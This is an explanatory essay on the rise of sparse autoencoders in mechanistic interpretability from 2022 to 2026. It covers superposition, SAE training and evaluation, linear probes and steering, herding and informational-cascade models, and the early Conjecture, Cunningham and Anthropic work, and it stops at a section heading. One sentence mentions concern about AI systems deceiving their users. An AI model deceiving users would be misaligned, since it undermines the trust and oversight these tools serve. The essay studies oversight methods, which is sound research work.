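# The spread of sparse autoencoders through AI interpretability research, 2022–2026: herding or learning from evidence?

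## What a sparse autoencoder does and why researchers wanted one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger AI model as a short list of components. Researchers hope that each component matches a concept a person can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its outputs. Between 2023 and early 2025 much of that branch turned to SAEs, most visibly after publications by the AI company Anthropic. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had done much to develop the method, said it was giving SAEs lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. Judging whether researchers had been following the evidence or each other requires understanding what the method does and how hard it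 is to tell whether it works.

### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model whose parameters Google has published, the activation has 2,304 numbers at the points where researchers usually attach an SAE.

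At some points in a model, each number comes from its own neuron, a hidden unit that adds up weighted inputs and, in the simplest design, outputs zero when the sum is negative. If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, a person could read an activation more or less directly.

Some neurons can be understood individually. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves at one angle, or to dog heads in any pose. After thousands of hours studying neurons, they believed that the typical one was understandable. But they also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no common visual theme. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they make the connections in a network harder to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings,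 the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

In language models the problem looked worse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described in *Towards Monosemanticity* a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Both papers came from Anthropic, and their view became standard, though in 2026 some researchers went back to studying neurons because they doubted it.

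### The superposition hypothesis

The proposed explanation, superposition, assumes that a model represents many separate concepts, or features, each as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern across the whole list of numbers. A list of n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model could therefore store more features than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap a little. Each neuron would then take part in many features, so its activity alone would be hard to interpret.

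When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look faintly active too, and the model has to tolerate or filter out this interference. Interference is less of a problem when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features are then seldom active together. Many concepts in text are sparse. Arabic script, for example, made up 0.13% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while very common ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

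Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to check the idea. Each network had to compress a list of invented features x into a shorter list of numbers and then recover it, by computing ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on important features counted for more. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU step, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

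The experiment shows that networks can use superposition, and roughly when they do. It does not establish whether large language models use it, and the paper acknowledges that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which superposition was impossible and still found polysemantic neurons. They illustrate why with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic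 neuron, so polysemantic neurons on their own are fairly weak evidence for superposition.

The hypothesis still attracted researchers because it gave them a problem they could work on. If activations are sums of a few directions from a large fixed set, finding that set is a known mathematical problem called dictionary learning, and there are known conditions under which a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, can be recovered from a shorter list. Sparse autoencoders can attempt this with little computation, and several groups started using them in 2022 and 2023. Bricken and colleagues chose them over stronger algorithms because they can handle billions of examples and because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot read.

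### From activation to code and back

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and produces a code z, usually much longer than x, in which no entry is negative and most are zero. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the activation, written x̂. In the standard form, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out in slightly different letters:

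z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here W is again a table of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. D is the dictionary, which has one column for each entry of the code. Each column is a direction in activation space, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its entry and adds the results. An entry of the code is called a latent. Many papers use "feature" for both latents and real features of the model, but whether a latent matches a real feature has to be tested.

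Training adjusts W, D, b and c over a great many activations to make one quantity small:

||x − x̂||² + λΣ|z|

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of the code and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researcher picks. Researchers hope that a sparse code will also be readable, but neither term measures this directly. Halving every entry of the code and doubling the length of every dictionary direction would leave x̂ unchanged and halve the penalty, so researchers fix the length of each direction at one.

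A case with two numbers per activation and three latents shows what the penalty does. Let the dictionary directions have length one and stand 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

This is a small example of superposition, and Elhage and colleagues saw triangles among the arrangements in their toy networks. Set b to zero and take the activation x = (2, 0). The code (2, 0, 0) rebuilds it exactly. So does (3, 1, 1), because d₂ and d₃ add up to (−1, 0) and cancel the extra unit of d₁. Since the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount to every entry leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so infinitely many codes fit perfectly. The penalty distinguishes between them, since it is 2λ for (2, 0, 0) and 5λ for (3, 1, 1).

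The encoder has to compute that code in a single pass. Here it could use the dictionary directions as its weights. The overlaps of x with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns them into (2, 0, 0). The same encoder is less accurate when two features are active together. For x = d₂ + d₃ = (−1, 0), the right code is (0, 1, 1), but the encoder returns (0, ½, ½). The two directions partly cancel each other, so interference also causes errors in the SAE.

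The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the sizes of active latents, an effect researchers call shrinkage. In the earlier example of x = (2, 0), with λ = 0.1 and only the first entry allowed to be non-zero, the loss is (2 − z)² + 0.1z, which is smallest at z = 1.95. Lowering z from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' example, λ is 1 and the SAE gives ½ where the true value is 1. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured the effect in a trained SAE by keeping the same active latents and re-fitting only their sizes. The sizes rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. Newer designs work around the problem. The "gated" SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues applies the penalty only to the decision about which latents are on. The TopK design, which Gao,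 Dupré la Tour and colleagues used at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE that uses the same kind of sparse code to approximate what a model component computes, rather than to describe what an activation contains. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it as predicting a component's output from that component's input.

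### Judging an SAE without an answer key

Nobody has a list of the features inside a language model, so researchers can't count how many an SAE has found. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work and reported that they had found nothing satisfactory. Researchers use a few proxies instead.

L0 is the average number of non-zero entries in the code. Papers usually report it alongside reconstruction error, to show how close x̂ comes to x at a given L0. For a long time, researchers justified most new SAE designs by this trade-off. But an SAE can do very well on both measures and still be worthless. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation, which has one non-zero entry and perfect reconstruction but gives no insight. A more realistic failure is absorption, which Karvonen, Rager and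 colleagues (2025) illustrate in *SAEBench* using the example of pigs. Every pig is a mammal, so text about a pig should activate both a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent. An SAE can activate only one by learning a latent for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pig". This improves L0, but anyone who reads the second latent as "mammal" will wrongly conclude that text about a pig doesn't mention a mammal.

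An SAE can reconstruct its data fairly well without finding the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Each design accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent, while TopK recovered 43%. Because the data were artificial and the directions random, these results don't show what share of the features in a real model an SAE recovers.

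Squared error also doesn't reflect how sensitive the model is to each error, so a small error can still do a lot of damage. Researchers therefore run the language model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token. They usually report this as "loss recovered", where 100% is the performance of the unmodified model and 0% is its performance when the activation is replaced with zeros. Replacing the activation with zeros does so much damage that even a poor SAE scores high. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 98.2%. They preferred to compare the result with models trained with less computing power, and found that the same substitution left GPT-4 predicting text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. I think the second figure is more informative, though neither measures whether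 the latents mean anything.

Automated interpretability scores are supposed to measure how meaningful latents are. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the procedure for neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses a cheaper version, in which a language model sees 40 short passages on which a latent is active and describes what they share. A language model then gets the description and a fresh set of passages, and is scored on how well it picks out the ones on which the latent is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) scored descriptions by the correlation between predicted and actual activation values, and reported results for the first five latents of one SAE, unselected. Three of the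 five were described as "instances of the letter 'W'" and words beginning with it, which scored 0.55, legal terms, which scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object", which scored −0.11.

These scores can be high even when a description is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" scored well under the original method. The scores also mainly measure how well a description predicts what activates a latent, and leave out the latent's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation but is activated by inputs with no simple description, and they proposed a separate test for such latents.

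Null tests gave more worrying results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the interpretability scores were close to those for trained models, especially at larger sizes. A random network has learned nothing, so the scores must partly reflect structure in the text that survives random processing. The latents from random networks did differ in that they tended to respond to only one or a few tokens and did not grow more abstract in later layers. Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead, holding its dictionary or its encoder at or near random values, and got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for full training. A high score is therefore good evidence that a description predicts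 when a latent fires, but poor evidence that the model learned the concept or uses it.

More elaborate benchmarks have helped only somewhat. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the tests in SAEBench and found two on which an SAE's score could fall as it trained longer. The most reliable of these tests checks whether a few latents are enough to predict human labels across 113 datasets.

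### Probes, steering and the question of labels

That test uses an older and simpler tool, the linear probe. For example, to find out whether a model's activations reveal that a user is asking for something harmful, researchers collect requests, label each one harmful or harmless, and record the activations x for each. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant a so that w·x + a is positive for the harmful requests and negative for the rest. The weights give one direction for one property, and researchers measure how often the probe is right using labelled requests held back from training.

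Steering uses directions to change a model's behaviour. A common method takes the average activation over examples that have some property, subtracts the average over examples that lack it, and adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it runs. With an SAE, one can instead raise or lower a latent, which pushes the activation along that latent's dictionary direction. To check that a latent for Arabic script pushed the output towards Arabic, Bricken and colleagues held it at its highest observed value while their small model continued the sequence 1, 2, 3 up to 10. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that replacing x with an edited reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, so the measured effect includes that loss as well as the edit. Adding only the change, D(z′ −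 z), to x, where z′ is the edited code, avoids the loss.

Probes and difference-of-averages steering need labeled examples of a property that somebody has chosen in advance. An SAE is unsupervised. It trains on raw activations, and people (or language models) name the latents afterwards. This was much of the attraction for researchers who worry about AI systems deceiving their users in ways nobody has anticipated, because nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of.

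What counts as a fair test of an SAE also depends on whether the task has labels. If it does, the obvious baseline is a probe on the original activations, a simpler method that the SAE has to beat, and Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that the two should get the same information. Without labels there is no probe to compare with, so a researcher who thinks an SAE has found something new has to check the latent's description against fresh text, including near misses, and then test whether changing the latent changes the model's output as the description predicts.

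## How herding differs from learning, and what each would leave behind

A researcher in 2023 or 2024 could train an SAE, read through its latents and still not know whether the method worked, because there is no known correct set of latents to compare them with. A researcher in doubt has good reason to watch what other people choose, since they may know more. Economists have shown that when people learn from each other's choices in this way, a whole population can settle on the wrong option even though every member reasons correctly.

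### How a cascade starts

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe people who decide one after another whether to adopt something that is as likely to be worth adopting as not. Each person receives a private signal about whether it is worth adopting, which is right with probability p, and sees everyone's earlier choices but not their signals.

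Suppose that adopting is in fact right and that p is 0.7. The first person follows their own signal. The second can infer that signal from the first choice. If the second person's signal agrees with it, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person flips a coin. Two adoptions in a row can therefore come about in two ways:

- Both signals are favourable, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
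- The first signal is favourable, the second is not, and the coin lands on adopting, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.105.

The total is 0.595. The same sum for two rejections is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195. In the remaining 0.21 of cases, the first two people choose differently, which leaves the third in the same position as the first.

After two adoptions, the third person adopts regardless of their own signal, which starts an informational cascade. Two adoptions have probability 0.595 if adopting is right and, by symmetry, 0.195 if it is wrong, so they favour adopting by about 3 to 1. An unfavourable private signal counts against it by only 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. The fourth person knows this, so they learn nothing from the third person's choice and face the same odds, as does everyone after them.

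Sooner or later, two matching choices almost certainly start a cascade, and about 25% of cascades (0.195 / 0.79) are wrong. If people pooled their signals instead, a majority vote among 25 independent signals of the same quality would be wrong less than 2% of the time, and among 100 signals less than once in ten thousand. Cascades are wrong more often because people's choices stop revealing their signals once a cascade starts, so the group can't use all the information its members have.

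Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached a similar result and gives an example with two restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 have signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first, so the second diner follows the slight initial preference for A, and the other 98 also choose A. The second diner chose reasonably, but by ignoring a good signal they kept later diners from learning of it. Banerjee shows that a large enough group would do better if its first few members had to choose without seeing one another's choices.

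Who goes first also matters, because a laboratory that knows more than its followers can leave researchers in a field less well informed than they would otherwise be. If the best-informed person goes first, the second person follows, however small the leader's advantage, and the whole cascade rests on one signal. If the leader is slightly less well informed than the others, the second person uses their own signal and everyone from the third onwards is better off. Bikhchandani and colleagues concede that a completely decisive leader is often unrealistic.

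### Why cascades break easily

The thousandth adopter in a cascade has no better evidence than the third, because the odds in favour of adopting are still about 3 to 1. If somebody then publishes a result against adopting, of a kind that is right only 60% of the time, the odds fall to about 2 to 1, and a person whose private signal is unfavourable now rejects. The published result is weaker than any one person's private signal, yet it ends a cascade of any length. People go back to using their own evidence, though they don't necessarily all switch, and their choices become informative again.

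A little public evidence therefore makes the correct cascade much more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private signals are right 75% of the time, a group of 1,000 ends up in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and ten per thousand raise it to 0.98. Conformity is harder to break when people punish dissenters or benefit directly from doing what others do, and it gets harder to break as the crowd grows.

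Unlike Banerjee's diners, scientists publish their evidence as well as their choices. When people can see the evidence behind earlier choices, enough contrary evidence eventually changes everyone's mind. A true cascade in research therefore requires evidence that people never see, don't read or can't assess, such as failed experiments that nobody writes up. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought these conditions were common enough to use science as an example. They expected a theory's adoption to depend on the reputation of its early supporters, because few physicists can check the evidence for every major theory.

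Herding also depends on whether choices are all-or-nothing. Banerjee points out that it need not occur when people can vary their choices finely enough to reveal what they know. A research group that assigns two of its twenty people to a method reveals more about its doubts than one that can only join or stay out.

### Credit, and the risk of stopping too soon

The way a field rewards people can also reduce or preserve its variety. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, summarises two well-known arguments based on mathematical models. According to the slides, Philip Kitcher argues that scientists who want fame may serve science better than those who want only the truth, and Michael Strevens argues that the priority rule, which gives the credit to whoever is first, encourages a useful spread of methods.

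For example, suppose ten researchers can choose between a method with a 60% chance of success and one with a 30% chance. One person is enough to find out whether either works, and each successful method earns a prize that the researchers who chose it share equally. If everyone backs the likelier method, the community succeeds 60% of the time. But each researcher can then expect only 6% of a prize, while the first to switch can expect 30%. Researchers who want the largest expected share will keep switching until seven are on the first method and three on the second. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is then 72%.

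Banerjee also tested the effect of a larger reward for the first person to choose correctly, and suggested academia as a place with such rewards. Herding weakened but did not disappear, because a big enough crowd still persuaded later choosers to give up on the larger reward.

Even without herding, a community can abandon a good option too early. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines four medical researchers who give a new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better than the old one. The new treatment is in fact better. Each researcher works on whichever treatment looks more promising to them, and only work on the new one produces evidence about which is better. The two who favor the new treatment test it, and each gets a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance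 if it is worse. Once all four have shared these results, even the most optimistic gives the new treatment only a 46% chance of being better, so nobody tests it again. When the new treatment is better, both tests will be discouraging 16% of the time. Had the most optimistic researcher not heard about the other's result, they would still have put the chance at 56% and kept testing.

Zollman then simulated small communities that differed in who could see whose results, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Communities in which everyone saw all the results were the fastest to reach the truth when they did reach it, but they were also the most likely to give up on the better treatment. Communities arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but more reliable.

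In these simulations, limited sharing helps less when the better option is easier to recognise. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed this in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) by rerunning this kind of simulation with larger differences between the options. Zollman (2025) has since concluded that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe. So rapid sharing among AI researchers isn't, by itself, evidence of a mistake. The simulations are most relevant where results are noisy and an abandoned option produces no more evidence.

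### A bandwagon in cancer research

These models leave out most of what working scientists worry about, such as equipment, grants and jobs. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) focuses on those concerns. It examines how the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes, spread rapidly through US cancer research up to 1986. The study drew on interviews, observation in university and company laboratories, courses and documents.

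The theory came with tools. By the early 1980s biologists could buy standard materials for manipulating DNA and follow published "cookbooks", and oncogene researchers sent out the probes needed to find their genes. One laboratory received so many requests that a technician handled them full-time, until a non-profit supplier took over the job. Fujimura argues that the theory and tools together gave people "doable" problems, meaning projects they could afford, finish and publish. The US National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 projects with $103.2 million in 1987. Relabelling may explain some of that growth, because the agency created the category only in 1983. But its funding for genetic manipulation in cancer research, for which it had earlier figures, also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

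By 1984, Fujimura concludes, researchers were joining mainly because others already had. A graduate student who had switched from immunology quoted a professor's advice: "There's the funding, go for it." The student switched because the crowd had made the work easier to fund and more useful for a career, not because the crowd's choice suggested the theory was true, though from outside this would look like a cascade. Oncogenes are now an established part of cancer biology, so the theory was not a fad. A bandwagon can form around a good idea, and its existence doesn't tell us whether the idea is good. Fujimura studied only one case, a successful one, so we can't tell from it how often similar packages fail to attract anyone.

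### How prestige carries ideas

Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, combined hiring records from all 205 computer science departments that grant doctorates in the US and Canada with about 200,000 publications to find when each department took up any of five research topics. In 88 of the 241 adoptions they found (37%), the department had hired someone who already worked on the topic.

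In 81% of those 88 cases, the idea moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. This is partly to be expected, because only 9–14% of computer science hires move up in prestige. The researchers shuffled the titles of papers to see how often hiring would appear to bring in a topic by chance. Hiring appeared to bring in four topics more often than expected by chance, but the result was not clear for deep learning, the approach behind modern AI. The researchers suggest that deep learning may have been so popular that departments took it up without needing to hire anyone.

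They also simulated ideas spreading along the hiring links, with a fixed chance of transmission that represented an idea's quality. Ideas that started at prestigious universities spread further, and the advantage was greatest for weaker ideas. Part of this advantage follows from their measure of prestige, which was how well a department places its graduates. But nobody in the simulation judges an idea by where it came from, so a prestigious institution can spread its ideas simply because many other institutions hire its graduates.

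### Four causes and the evidence each leaves

At least four things could lead many researchers to take up the same method. They may have seen the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion. They may be deferring to a group they think knows better, which is the cause closest to an informational cascade. Shared tools may have made the method easy to try. Or the method may produce work that journals, funders and employers reward. The table lists the evidence each cause should leave behind. These predictions are inferences from the mechanisms above.

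| | Shared evidence | Deference to prestige | Shared tools | Rewards for publishable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Groups join after informative results, whoever published them | Groups join after a famous group does, even if similar results were already public | Groups join when code, trained models or data appear | Groups join as conferences, funders and employers show interest |
| Independent replication | Early and fairly common | Rare, because newcomers rely on the original | Many papers, but often built on the same few trained models | Rare, because repeating work earns little; many small extensions |
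| Early use of baselines | Common, because the answer could change people's choice | Rare, and mostly by outsiders | Depends on what the tools make easy to compare | Mostly comparisons with earlier versions of the same method |
| Stated reasons | Particular results | Who else is working on the method | Cost and convenience | Open problems, funding and jobs |
| When a leader leaves | People check the leader's reasons against their own results | Many leave quickly, including some whose own results were good | Little changes while the tools still work | People leave once reviewers and funders lose interest |

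For the SAE episodes, timing is weak evidence by itself. A famous laboratory often has the most computing power and therefore the best results, so a rush to join after its paper fits both learning and deference. It helps to see how people responded to a similar result from a less famous group. Stated reasons are also weak evidence, because researchers seldom admit to imitation or career motives in scientific papers. Fujimura learned about those motives by asking people in person.

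Baseline comparisons are more informative. A linear probe takes little compute to train, so if researchers went a long time without comparing SAEs with probes on tasks where both could be used, it would be hard to argue that evidence was driving their choices. Researchers looking for concepts that nobody had labelled could reasonably reply that the comparison was irrelevant to their goal, but only if they had tested how well SAEs find such concepts.

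How researchers react when a leader stops using sparse autoencoders can also mislead. If the leader published negative results, everyone has new evidence, and those who quickly follow may be learning sensibly. Researchers whose own results were good are more informative. If they leave without finding anything wrong with those results, they are probably deferring to the leader. Those who stay may have their own evidence, or they may stay only because they already have a lot of working code.

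The causes also reinforce one another. One group's prestige can attract funding, the funding can pay for tools, and the tools can make it easy for others to gather real evidence. An episode can have several causes, and their relative importance may change from year to year.

### Why a failed method may have been a good bet

None of these tests depends on whether the method eventually succeeded, because a choice of method has to be judged by the evidence people could have had at the time, including evidence from experiments they had the resources to run. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of working and would be worth ten times as much as a safe alternative if it did. Its expected value is twice the alternative's, so people who chose it may have chosen well even if it failed.

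Herding and learning can be hard to tell apart, as the history of stomach ulcers shows. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria that had colonised the stomach in samples from more than 1,000 patients. On the usual account, this persuaded most researchers to drop the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, which Warren and Marshall later showed to be largely correct. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. A better stain existed, but it would have been an odd choice for stomach tissue, so other researchers had little reason to suspect the result. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reopens the question of whether Palmer's study was the main reason researchers dropped the idea. Even so, those who trusted a large, careful study were not herding, although they reached the same wrong conclusion.

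## 2022–2023: several groups arrive at the same method

The idea behind sparse autoencoders was decades old when Anthropic made them famous, and another group had already published results from a language model. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether the brain represents images with a sparse code. They had a computer look for a set of components that could be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild small patches of natural photographs. The components it found were short edges at various angles, much like those that many neurons in the brain's first visual area respond to.

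Language researchers later applied sparse coding to word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words. Arora and colleagues showed in 2018 that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings, and that sparse coding can recover those separate vectors. Bricken and colleagues also cite Subramanian and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors, and Yun and colleagues, who applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer language model in 2021. Olshausen was one of Yun's co-authors.

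Interest in the method grew after September 2022, when Elhage and colleagues published their work on superposition. They suggested three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, use dictionary learning to find the features afterwards, or combine the two.

### Conjecture's test on artificial data

Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tried the second option. They published the results in December 2022 in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

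They first generated artificial activations from known directions, so they could check what the SAE learned. There were twice as many directions as numbers in each activation, some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. To score an SAE, they found the learned direction closest to each true direction, measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match, and averaged the results. With a suitable penalty, the SAE recovered almost all the true directions, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary.

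This slightly surprised them, because they had thought an SAE might rebuild its input well while learning the wrong directions. But their artificial data were fairly easy, with only two directions per dimension, compared with 32 in Korznikov and colleagues' later test.

The results from a real language model were much less clear. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained a small six-layer model on Wikipedia and fitted SAEs to the activity of its neurons. They didn't know the correct directions for this model, so they used three indirect signs that had pointed to the right settings on the artificial data. One was whether dictionaries of different sizes learned the same directions, since incorrect dictionaries would be unlikely to agree. On the language model the dictionaries often disagreed, and the other two signs were also hard to interpret.

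Conjecture's researchers warned that training SAEs for the largest models might cost more than training the models themselves, and wrote that building models without superposition looked increasingly attractive. They published early so that others could start work on the method. Sharkey later suspected that the SAEs for the language model had not trained for long enough. He also regretted giving a tentative estimate that the model held over 100,000 features, because many people read too much into it.

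In *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides on work from early 2023, the same three researchers returned to the mismatch using a far smaller language model. The results looked much more like those from the artificial data.

### Cunningham and colleagues test open models

Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs Smith and Robert Huben took up the method next, under Sharkey's supervision. They came from several small research organisations and began by checking Conjecture's work. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so the June 2023 post *Replication* came with new code, which reproduced the result on artificial data. In July, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023) gave a first comparison on a real model.

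The full paper followed in September. Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small models with open weights. They attached their SAEs to the residual stream, the running activation that each layer takes as input and adds to. They trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so almost any research group could repeat the work.

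They used automated interpretability scores to compare 150 latents with the same number of directions from each of four alternatives:

- the individual numbers in the activation;
- random directions;
- principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most;
- independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data are least like a bell curve.

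The latents scored much higher in the early layers of Pythia-70M. By layer 4 they were level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues thought the scoring method might partly explain this, because it ignored the latents' effects on the output.

The scores are also harder to interpret as evidence for superposition because dictionaries with *fewer* entries than the activation has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. A small dictionary might still pick out some overlapping features, but its high scores can't show that the model has more features than dimensions.

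The team also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They then ran the model with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the latents, and measured how many of the values they had to copy into the first run before its predictions resembled those of the second. They had to copy fewer values with SAE latents than with principal components, and a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty gave no such benefit. This is better evidence than the interpretability scores because it tests the model's behaviour, although it covers one simple task.

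Cunningham and colleagues also reported serious problems. Replacing the activation at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its SAE reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so a higher value means worse predictions. SAEs trained on neurons had many "dead" latents that never became active. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents may have been active enough to score.

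None of the four alternatives used labels, so the comparison couldn't tell anyone whether SAEs were better than linear probes where labels exist.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

On 4 October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken and colleagues used a model that had a single layer with 512 neurons and was smaller than the one Cunningham's team had used. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham's team. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis concerned one with 4,096.

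Co-author Adam Jermyn tested whether the latents were easier to understand than the neurons by rating a random sample of both without knowing which were which. Jermyn read text that activated each one, including text that activated it only weakly, because a neuron that seems clear when strongly active can look muddled when weakly active. Jermyn then wrote an explanation for each and scored it out of 14, based on confidence in the explanation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the text and the tokens that the neuron or latent made more likely.

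The median neuron scored 0, which meant Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median score for latents was 12, with each level of activity scored separately. Bricken and colleagues considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

Such a wide gap is hard to explain by chance or mild bias, but it comes from one rater's scores for 162 latents and neurons. The comparison also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, about 11%, because they were dead or almost never active. The scoring favoured a single specific explanation, so a neuron with two clear but unrelated meanings could do badly even if a person could describe both. The neurons also came from a very small model, so the score of 0 is a poor guide to neurons in general. Some researchers returned to the question of how interpretable neurons are in 2026.

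Latents also did better than neurons in other tests, though by a smaller margin. In one, Anthropic's language model Claude was given a description of a latent or neuron and asked to tell apart random tokens and tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model from a different random starting point and looked for matching latents. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is useful evidence that the latents were not accidents of one training run, but two models trained on the same text might agree because of patterns in the text. The team therefore trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. This SAE had many latents for single tokens, but the team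 couldn't make much sense of the others. They judged this by eye, whereas Heap and colleagues later used automated scores and found them to be similar for trained and random models.

Neel Nanda, who later led the Google DeepMind team that gave SAEs lower priority, published an independent check alongside the paper. He trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its latents were interpretable. However, more than half of the latents were almost never active, and nearly all of these responded to the same direction, which he could not interpret. He also released two trained SAEs and a tutorial, so newcomers could examine latents without training anything.

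### "Engineering rather than science"

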